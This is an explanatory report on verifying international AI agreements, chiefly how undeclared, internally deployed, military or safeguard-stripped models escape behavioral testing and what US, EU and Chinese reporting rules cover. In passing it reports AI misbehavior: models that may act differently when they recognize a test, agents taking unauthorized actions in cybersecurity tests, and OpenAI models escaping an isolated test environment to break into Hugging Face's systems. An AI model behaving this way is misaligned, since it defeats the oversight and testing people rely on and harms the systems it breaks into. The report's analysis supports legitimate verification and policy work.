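# Undeclared and internally deployed AI models in international verification

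## What does a check on submitted AI models prove, and what does it leave out?

International verification of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking that states follow the rules they have agreed on for AI models. The idea comes from arms control, where rivals have long inspected one another's weapons and nuclear plants. The United States and China, which make the most powerful models, have announced no such agreement on AI, but researchers in both countries have studied how one might work. Much of that research involves behavioral verification, in which the parties test what a model does, or can do, and compare the results with an agreed limit.

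Suppose states A and B agree that neither will have an AI model able to help someone make a biological weapon. State A submits the model that its leading company sells to the public. State B's testers spend weeks on it, and it passes every test. Meanwhile, a stronger model that could give the forbidden help runs on a closed network belonging to state A's armed forces. State A is in breach even though nobody falsified a test result. The stronger model is an undeclared model, meaning that the agreement covers it but state A left it off its declaration, the formal list of the models, sites or computing uses that fall under the agreement.

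### What a test of a model involves

A model of this sort is a program whose behavior depends mostly on its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the program and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialized chips working for months in large data centers. Inference means running the finished model, when chips use the weights to compute an answer to someone's request.

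A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, that stored data and algorithms take up little physical space, which is one reason their scheme tracks chips instead.

A red line is an agreed limit on what a model may do or be able to do. A behavioral red line concerns the model's conduct rather than, say, its size or the amount of computing that went into it. Some of these limits are about capability, such as whether the model can give working help with a pathogen if a skilled user pushes it. Others are about propensity, meaning what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything improper. As an example of propensity, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong,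 2026) cites an August finding by Britain's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) during controlled cybersecurity tests.

To test for a red line, the parties must first define it in measurable terms, such as a score that a model must stay below on a particular set of tasks. The testers then get access to the model, give it the tasks, grade its output and compare the score with the limit.

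Giving a rival access to a model is difficult because the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. One proposed solution is Confidential Computing, a security feature built into some chips. Both sides read the test program in advance. The program then receives the encrypted model and encrypted questions, and releases only a very short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK institute has run a pilot of confidential testing with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues still expect that a capable attacker could break current versions of the technology.

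Even for a submitted model, testing gives stronger evidence that a dangerous capability is present than that it is absent. If the model produces working instructions for a forbidden pathogen, it has the capability. If it doesn't, it may lack the capability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. The model might also recognize the test. Dong warns that models may behave differently when they do, and concludes that a one-off certificate is not enough and checks must be continuous. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could also recognize the tester's prompts or internet address and send back doctored answers. They add that a score below a threshold may not capture what worried governments when they set it.

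Better testing could reduce all of these problems. It would do nothing about the model on the military network.

### Correct and complete

Inspectors distinguish between a declaration's correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and its completeness (whether the state declared everything it should have). A behavioral test can support only correctness, because it measures only the submitted model. State A's public model would have produced the same scores if the military model had never existed.

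For example, state B might initially think there is a 30% chance that state A is hiding a model. If the submitted model would pass whether or not state A is hiding another, a pass is no evidence about the hidden one, and state B's estimate should stay at 30%. A pass could even raise the estimate, because a state that does its dangerous work elsewhere can submit a harmless model, and so may be more likely to pass than an honest state. If a cheating state would certainly pass and an honest state would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises state B's estimate to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80), or about 35%. These figures are invented, but whenever cheating states pass at least as often as honest ones, a pass is no evidence that a state has submitted all its models.

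Baker and colleagues build this distinction into a framework adapted from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear plants. Organizations that own or use AI chips on a large scale would confidentially declare which large computing clusters they own and what they do with them. A verifier would then have to establish four things. The last column below applies each to state A.

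| Part | What the verifier must establish | How state A could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared models and outputs really came from the declared training and inference | It submits a tame model and gives its users a different one under the same name |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | It openly submits a model that crosses the line and hopes that the testers miss it |
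| 2.A | Known data centers did no large-scale work beyond what the state declared | It trains the military model in a declared data center and leaves that job out of the records |
| 2.B | No hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, exist that could serve for violations | It builds a data center on a military base and tells nobody |

If every declared large-scale use of AI chips complies with the rules, and there are no undeclared large-scale uses, then all large-scale uses comply. Parts 1.A and 1.B together cover the first condition (correctness and compliance), and Parts 2.A and 2.B cover the second (completeness).

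Behavioral testing belongs to part 1.B. It depends on 1.A, because a perfect score means little if the tested model is not the one that people use. It does not address 2.A or 2.B, where the imaginary case fails. Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that a verifier with a flawless set of tests could still "be unaware of hidden models that should be tested". They also point out that examining only the AI products a country offers to the public would miss large non-public deployments, such as disinformation farms, cyberattack operations and unsafe research. A model can also stay hidden in more ordinary ways, such as internal deployment, where a company uses it only for its own work.

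According to the paper, a gap in one part matters a lot even if the other three are strong, because a state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of the four and will choose the one with the lowest chance of detection. If a verifier would catch 90% of violations under each of three parts and 10% under the fourth, its overall chance of catching a careful cheat is close to 10%. Raising the detection rate for model testing from 90% to 99% would not change that figure. The paper describes this as a rough rule. The weakest part might be very expensive to exploit, which could push a state toward a riskier route, or the state might spread small violations over several parts.

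The framework also covers only "large-scale" computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over multiple months. They chose this definition partly to keep inspectors out of small businesses and people's homes. Training state A's military model would very likely count. Running the finished model for a few hundred officers probably would not, and the paper concedes that it is "not clear" a frontier model must run at scale to be dangerous. A verifier who missed the training might therefore not detect the model when it is used. The framework's logic also doesn't settle how well anyone could do compute accounting (2.A) or find hidden sites (2.B), and the paper describes many of the necessary technologies as unbuilt or untested.

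### Where the red-line proposals came from

The idea that rivals should agree on limits to AI behavior owes much to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Their March 2024 statement from Beijing set out five red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it could do these things. Their July 2025 statement from Shanghai called for red lines that outsiders could verify, and tied them to both what a system can do and what it is inclined to do.

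Each of the Beijing lines is worded to cover every AI system. Tests can show that the systems tested stay within a line, but showing that "no AI system" crosses it also requires some assurance that the list of systems is complete.

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, the group behind the Dialogues, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims, and groups the ways of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it treats as complementary. It also discusses how the two sides might research verification tools that both would trust. Its stated aim is to support dialogue ahead of more capable systems that may need more ambitious measures, and it says that the mechanisms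 differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

Dong, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a bolder case from the Chinese side. Dong thinks the two powers should cooperate before they rebuild trust, the reverse of the order people often suggest, since Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections precisely because trust was missing. Dong would have evaluators examine a model's most troubling capabilities before its release, and developers keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. These measures would considerably strengthen parts 1.A and 1.B. They would help with an undeclared model only if the record-keeping covered the machines running that model, and a state hiding a model has every reason to prevent that.

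### What the two governments have agreed

Official diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the first exchange as part of the countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

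Both governments confirmed the arrangement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The texts provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and for a communication channel for incidents.

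An incident channel could reveal an undeclared model, but only if the model caused trouble and its owner chose to report it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Earlier hotlines have not always worked. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. They also see the absence of private companies, which build most of the models in question, as a gap.

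In November, ahead of a Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taken literally, the phrase excludes the military model in the imaginary case, because state A never intends to release it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less forthcoming at about the same time. He told reporters that there had been technical-level conversations and that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

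Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise would be hard to check by testing models, even if the armed forces handed them over, because the same model can be used in a chain of command where an officer approves each strike or in one where nobody does, and its answers to a tester's questions could be the same in both.

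None of the public statements from September to November obliges the United States or China to declare its models, submit one for testing or admit an inspector. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

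## How can a strong model stay out of a state's declaration?

Neither the United States nor China breaks an agreement today by keeping a model to itself. Under a future agreement, some omissions from a declaration would be violations and others would be allowed. In the imaginary case, state A hid a military model on a closed network, but it could have left a strong model off its list in other ways. A company might let only its own staff use the model. A developer might keep an undeclared variant of a declared model. A covert project might build a model on computers that other states don't know about.

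### Training takes far more chips than use

Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of AI computing capacity, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the developer gets 40% of that in practice, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time takes roughly 29,000 chips.

Suppose the finished model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, for a total of 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can hold a copy, with some memory left to run it. A few hundred officers, who wouldn't all be using it at once, might need only a few copies and fewer than 100 chips.

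These are assumptions, since leading developers rarely publish the size of their models. Some uses also take far more computing than answering officers' questions. For example, OpenAI put 10,000 AI agents to work together on a single mathematics problem, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Omitted model | Who would know of it | Breach or exemption | Chips for training | Chips for use |
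|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company model that only staff use | Many employees and a few outside assessors | Exempt if the duty to declare starts at release | Tens of thousands for months | Dozens to many thousands, depending on how much staff rely on it |
| Military or intelligence model | Cleared users and suppliers | Exempt if the agreement leaves out national security, otherwise a breach | None beyond the original run for a public model, a full run for a new one | Under 100 for a small unit, far more for a whole force |
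| Undeclared variant of a declared model | Possibly one small team at the developer | Depends on what the declaration counts as one model | Few or none | The same as for the declared model, perhaps on the same machines |
| Model from a covert project | The project's members and sponsors | Breach | A full run, or none if the project copies existing weights | Dozens or more |

### Why companies use a model before they sell it

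Researchers disagree on whether a model available to the public can also count as internally deployed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, limits the term to systems that nobody outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models sold to the public if they do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining the systems that train their successors.

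Developers use a model internally before selling it, partly because they have to build, test and refine it first. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Staff can use the model in the meantime, and Stix and colleagues think AI companies have unusually good reasons to do this. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labor. A model that does part of their work speeds up the development of the next model, which can do more of it, so the leading company may pull further ahead.

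The same reasoning suggests that some models will never go on sale, because a company that sells such a model gives its competitors the tool that gave it the lead. Stix and colleagues expected a growing number of the most capable systems to stay internal, "possibly for the entirety of their service period". However, GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases between 2018 and May 2026, suggests that developers' incentive to release widely has grown as they have turned from research organizations into businesses.

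In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), the evaluation nonprofit METR argued that developers should test a model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it widely, rather than waiting until release. Testing before sale suits cars and toys, where the customer bears most of the risk, but a powerful AI model can do harm before it has any customers. A thief can copy the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. Somebody can steal the weights even after the company stops using the model, for as long as the company keeps them.

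A model can have dangerous abilities before its release, as OpenAI's Astra shows. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of internal development and testing grow with a model's abilities. It had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of one kind on hold. On September 1, with Astra still unreleased, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model could, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model with such abilities could cross an agreed limit on cyberattacks while its developer was still deciding how to release it.

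METR concedes in a footnote that keeping a model secret gives it some protection. This matters more between rival states than within one country. Delaney and Acharya note that a country trying to reach the frontier would have to steal the newest internal models, because waiting for their release would set it back by months. That country could learn from a declaration which company to break into. State A might therefore want to leave a staff-only model off its list even if the model complied with every red line.

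### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it opened the model to partners. The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, describes signs during training that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely, which it had never done before. On April 7, it gave access to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, having found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

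Anthropic's employees thus had the model for six weeks before those partners did, although outside testers, including government bodies, also examined it. Six weeks of internal use could go undeclared if states update their declarations every quarter, since a model could enter service just after one filing and go on sale before the next. Anthropic's own risk reporting had a similar lag. Its February report covered no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview clearly surpassed.

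In August, Anthropic disclosed another model, "Model 2", in its *Risk Report* (2026) and had no plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell them. Staff still used it heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists its uses as writing software, generating training data and automating other engineering work.

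*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, highlights two measurements of Model 2 from the company's 186-page report. On Anthropic's capability index, a single scale for comparing models, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had made available to outsiders. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The blogger guesses that 1.5 points is about a month of progress, and that this understates the gap because Anthropic may not have given Model 2 a full set of general skills. The research score also needs some caution, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than its successor, Mythos 5.

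Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement for internal work, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It also warned that its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in capability. The improvement may therefore be larger than measured.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, cites more than two dozen sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future top models internal permanently. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. She does cite one public result, in which a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than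 150 years. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

An unreleased model can cause trouble even if it isn't its developer's strongest. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to 日本時事新聞, this model was about the same scale as the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. A declaration that covered only each company's most capable model could easily have missed it.

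Developers also now release some models only to selected organizations. GovAI counts several from the first five months of 2026, including GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. A rival government can often test a public model without a treaty by buying access, but it can't do that with a model reserved for approved customers. Developers can also withdraw access, as Anthropic did with both Mythos and its widely available Fable model in response to US export controls.

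### When would the duty to declare begin?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs in an isolated environment. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. During external deployment, people and organizations outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

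An agreement could start the duty to declare at any of these stages. If the duty began at external deployment, state A's companies could use something like Model 2 for years without declaring it, and state A would still be in full compliance. Starting at internal deployment would cover Model 2 but miss the research stage, where OpenAI ran its 10,000 agents. Starting when training begins would leave the smallest gap, but companies would have to declare many experiments that come to nothing and tell a foreign government about new models long before their domestic competitors hear of them.

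The word "deploy" could also let a state leave a model out of its declaration. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to mean more than a public or commercial release. But it could also be read to cover only such releases, and a state that wanted to omit a model would choose that reading. An agreement meant to cover models used only by a developer's staff would have to mention them explicitly.

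A staff-only model isn't much of a secret inside the company, but people outside know less, and they usually learn about it on the company's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August findings for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. OpenAI has since begun letting outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess it from within, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

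Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models. They want developers to disclose how each one relates to the public models, what share of internal computing it uses and roughly how many employees have access. A declaration could include the same facts, but a state can pass on only what its companies tell it, and that depends partly on the state's reporting laws.

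### Models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for more sensitive networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the contracts were still unfinished. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was absent because of a dispute over its limits on military use, and that rival products were due to replace its Claude models on these networks.

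The US Defense Department gave three broad purposes for the AI tools (warfighting, intelligence and running the organization), but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how the department would use them. Demand is high, with more than 1.3 million personnel using GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, in its first five months.

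A secret network can run a publicly available model. The War Department did not say whether the classified versions differ from those on public sale, and they may be the same weights running on machines with no outside connection. If so, state B can learn a good deal about their capabilities from the public model, because the weights can do the same things on any network. It learns less about their propensities, because the armed forces may give the model different instructions, tools and data, and may ask the supplier to remove some of its refusals. Installing the model requires only enough chips to serve its users, not a new training run.

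State B's tests of the public model would reveal little about a stronger model built for the armed forces. Such a model would have required a large training run, perhaps in a commercial data center under contract. The May announcement is evidence that companies are putting their AI on closed networks, but not that a stronger, purpose-built model exists, though a government that had one would be unlikely to announce it.

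A page from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American effort as a break with earlier military AI, which mostly consisted of separate projects. According to the page, frontier models, cloud computing and operational data are being combined on classified networks into a lasting system that the armed forces can keep upgrading. A declaration of which model is on the network might therefore be out of date within a few months.

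There is less public information about the Chinese side. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, to answer military questions. This was also a public model adapted for military use, and it is too old and too small to indicate what China's armed forces use now.

Defense contractors make it even harder to separate civilian models from military ones. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta. It compares the resulting problem with one from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons.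 A civilian and a military model can also look the same, but neither emits anything to measure. Inspectors who had both files could compare them quickly, since a standard digital fingerprint changes if a single weight does, but the armed forces would first have to give them access to the closed network.

States will probably press for an exemption for national security systems. If the agreement included one, state A's military model would be lawful, and the red line would not apply where state B most fears a violation. Without an exemption, omitting the model from the declaration would be a breach, but only cleared users, their commanders and the supplier's cleared staff would know about it.

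### An undeclared variant of a declared model

State A could also declare a model truthfully and keep an undeclared second version of it. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests. If a developer removes these safeguards, the underlying capability remains.

Companies have good reasons to keep versions like this. Anthropic had a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards, and used it to assess catastrophic risks, where a refusal could hide the model's knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test that asked a helpful-only variant to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than the earlier Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

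Safeguards can also make a strong model look much weaker in tests. Mythos 5 and the public model Fable 5 have the same weights, but when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. A foreign tester with access only to Fable 5 would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8's hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed this arrangement, but a state that wanted to mislead a rival could use the same one in secret.

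Whether the omission was a breach would depend on what the declaration counts as one model. State A might list the public version and argue that the other is the same model with different settings. Listing every version would be impractical, because developers save snapshots throughout training, each with slightly different weights. The parties could instead require the developer to submit the version with the fewest safeguards, which would be the most informative one to test if the red line concerns capability. This still wouldn't cover a version that state A later trained further on, say, data about pathogens.

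Counting chips would do little to reveal a version of the model without safeguards. That version may already exist as a by-product of ordinary training. Even if removing the refusals took a thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations used to train the original, 29 chips could do it in 100 days. The variant could then run on the same declared machines as the official version, and perhaps only one small team would know. To detect it, a verifier would have to check that the answers leaving those machines came from the exact weights that state A declared.

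### A covert project on hidden computers

Secretly building a model in a data center that state A leaves off its list would be the clearest breach and the hardest to carry out. In the example above, state A would need 29,000 chips, a place to house them, the power to run and cool them, and engineers who could keep the work secret. Delaney and Acharya estimate that a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion in 2025. None of the 2026 disclosures concerns a project of this kind, but a successful one would not have appeared in them.

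Copying somebody else's model would make the project much cheaper, because it could skip training and start with the 16 chips that hold one copy. Delaney and Acharya describe two security failures that show how a thief might begin. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In Delaney and Acharya's account, nobody stole any weights in either incident.

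State A could ask one of its own companies for a copy of a model instead of stealing one. Stix and colleagues mention that AI companies may merge with government projects or come under partial state control. A model that only a company's staff had used could then move as a file to a military network or a hidden site, without a second training run to detect.

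## Would a government know which models its own companies use internally?

A state can't declare models it doesn't know about. State A's government might unintentionally leave a staff-only model off its declaration because the company that built the model never mentioned it. To state B, this would look the same as a deliberate omission. If state B later found the model, state A could plausibly blame the company.

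Some of what outsiders know about internal models comes from access that companies grant voluntarily. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call this the first cross-company assessment of the risks of internal deployment. METR estimated that these models were about two months ahead of the public ones on average, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). But companies can refuse requests like METR's, so a government that had to vouch that its list of internal models was complete would need a law requiring companies to report them.

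### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. This list overlaps considerably with the Beijing red lines.

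The summary covers risks, and the law does not require a developer to list its internal models, so one summary could cover five models without naming any. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to a third party, which Anthropic had no plans to do with Model 2.

The revenue threshold is meant to exempt small companies. It could also exempt a well-funded independent laboratory that uses its models only internally, because a company that sells nothing may have very little revenue.

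New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), also requires a large developer to file a statement before it develops or runs a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models. However, the new office that receives these statements can require further reports by rule, so it might be able to ask for a list of models without a new law.

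| Rules | What a developer reports about internal use | To whom, and how often | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same summary, plus the statement identifying the company | An office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule; the statement at least every two years | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
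| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general safety framework, and possibly a detailed report on the model | The EU's AI Office, with updates when the model changes materially | The office can request more documents |
| China's 2023 Interim Measures | Nothing, if the developer offers no service to the public | No filing | None |

SB 53's maximum fine is about a thousandth of Delaney and Acharya's estimate of the cost of a frontier training run in 2025. A fine that size might do little to deter a company with a strong reason to hide a model.

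All three Western regimes also require reports of serious incidents, including those involving internal models. The usual deadline is 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, and 2 to 15 days under the EU's Code. An internal model that caused no serious incident would not appear in these reports.

Another problem in the United States is that the federal government would file the declaration, but California and New York would hold the summaries of internal use. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. California's SB 53 lets state officials send the federal government incident reports and reports from employees, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries.

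California is still adding to its rules. It has adopted standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The state took further steps on mandatory standards and oversight on November 18, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If auditors are allowed to examine internal models, the state can check what companies put in their summaries.

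### Does the EU's law reach internal models?

The EU AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers a model that only the developer's staff use. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

The case for coverage begins with the Act's scope, which includes companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and the Act defines this to include supplying a system "for own use". A developer whose Paris staff use an internal coding tool would seem to qualify. The Act treats the model inside that tool separately, and a general-purpose model normally comes under the Act only when its developer places it on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model that has no tools or access to the company's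 computers, so Pistillo thinks this would cover most internal models. Otherwise, the Act might apply to a company's weaker, specialized internal systems but not to its most powerful ones.

The case against relies on several exemptions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before it enters service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 97 also says that the obligations shouldn't apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected.

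Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's rules on chemicals, which distinguish controlled laboratory-scale experiments from work aimed at a product. On this reading, the Act would exempt a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception, but would cover a model that helps to build the company's next commercial model.

The sentence about internal processes is harder for a company to avoid, though it could argue that its research assistant is useful but not essential to any product. Each side relies on a different part of Recital 97, which weakens both arguments because a recital can help a court interpret the Act but can't override its articles. Even under the broad reading, the Act probably wouldn't apply if a company's staff used a model only in California and nobody in the EU used its output.

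The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU AI Act, requires them to send the AI Office a detailed report with test results when they place a model on the market. If a model stays internal, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, expect regulators to see mainly the company's general safety framework. But they also think Recital 97 would treat most internal models in use as placed on the market, which would bring them under the Act. If so, the detailed report should arguably be due for those models too. Without it, the AI Office might know how a company manages risk but not that a particular model exists.

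### Military, research and non-public models

The EU Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A system that a company's own engineers also used would not meet that description, but a separate copy on a classified network probably would.

The two American laws define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body, which could matter for the models that companies supply to the Pentagon. The RAISE Act covers only nongovernmental persons, so it wouldn't apply to a model that an intelligence agency built for itself. The federal government doesn't need a state law to learn about its own models, but the officials who prepare a declaration may not have clearance to know about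 them.

New York exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they are "engaging in academic research" on AI models. SB 53 has no equivalent clause. A large university could meet SB 53's revenue test, but the law would apply only if the university trained, or began to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require providers to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if the services they offer to the public could shape public opinion. Article 2 excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore use a model like Model 2 for years without filing anything under these measures. Beijing might still learn of the model through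 state funding or by asking the company.

### Why the reports would leave gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in the American and European rules: their scope is unclear, their assessments don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators lack independent information.

Both state laws require developers to explain how they review risks when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. If 50 researchers use a model all day to design its successor, the company could argue that this is extensive use or that it isn't.

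Internal models can also change constantly, because no customers depend on a stable version. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may have quite different abilities and may have split into several variants, even though the company considered each change too small to report. The EU's Code requires updates after material changes, but the developer largely judges what is material.

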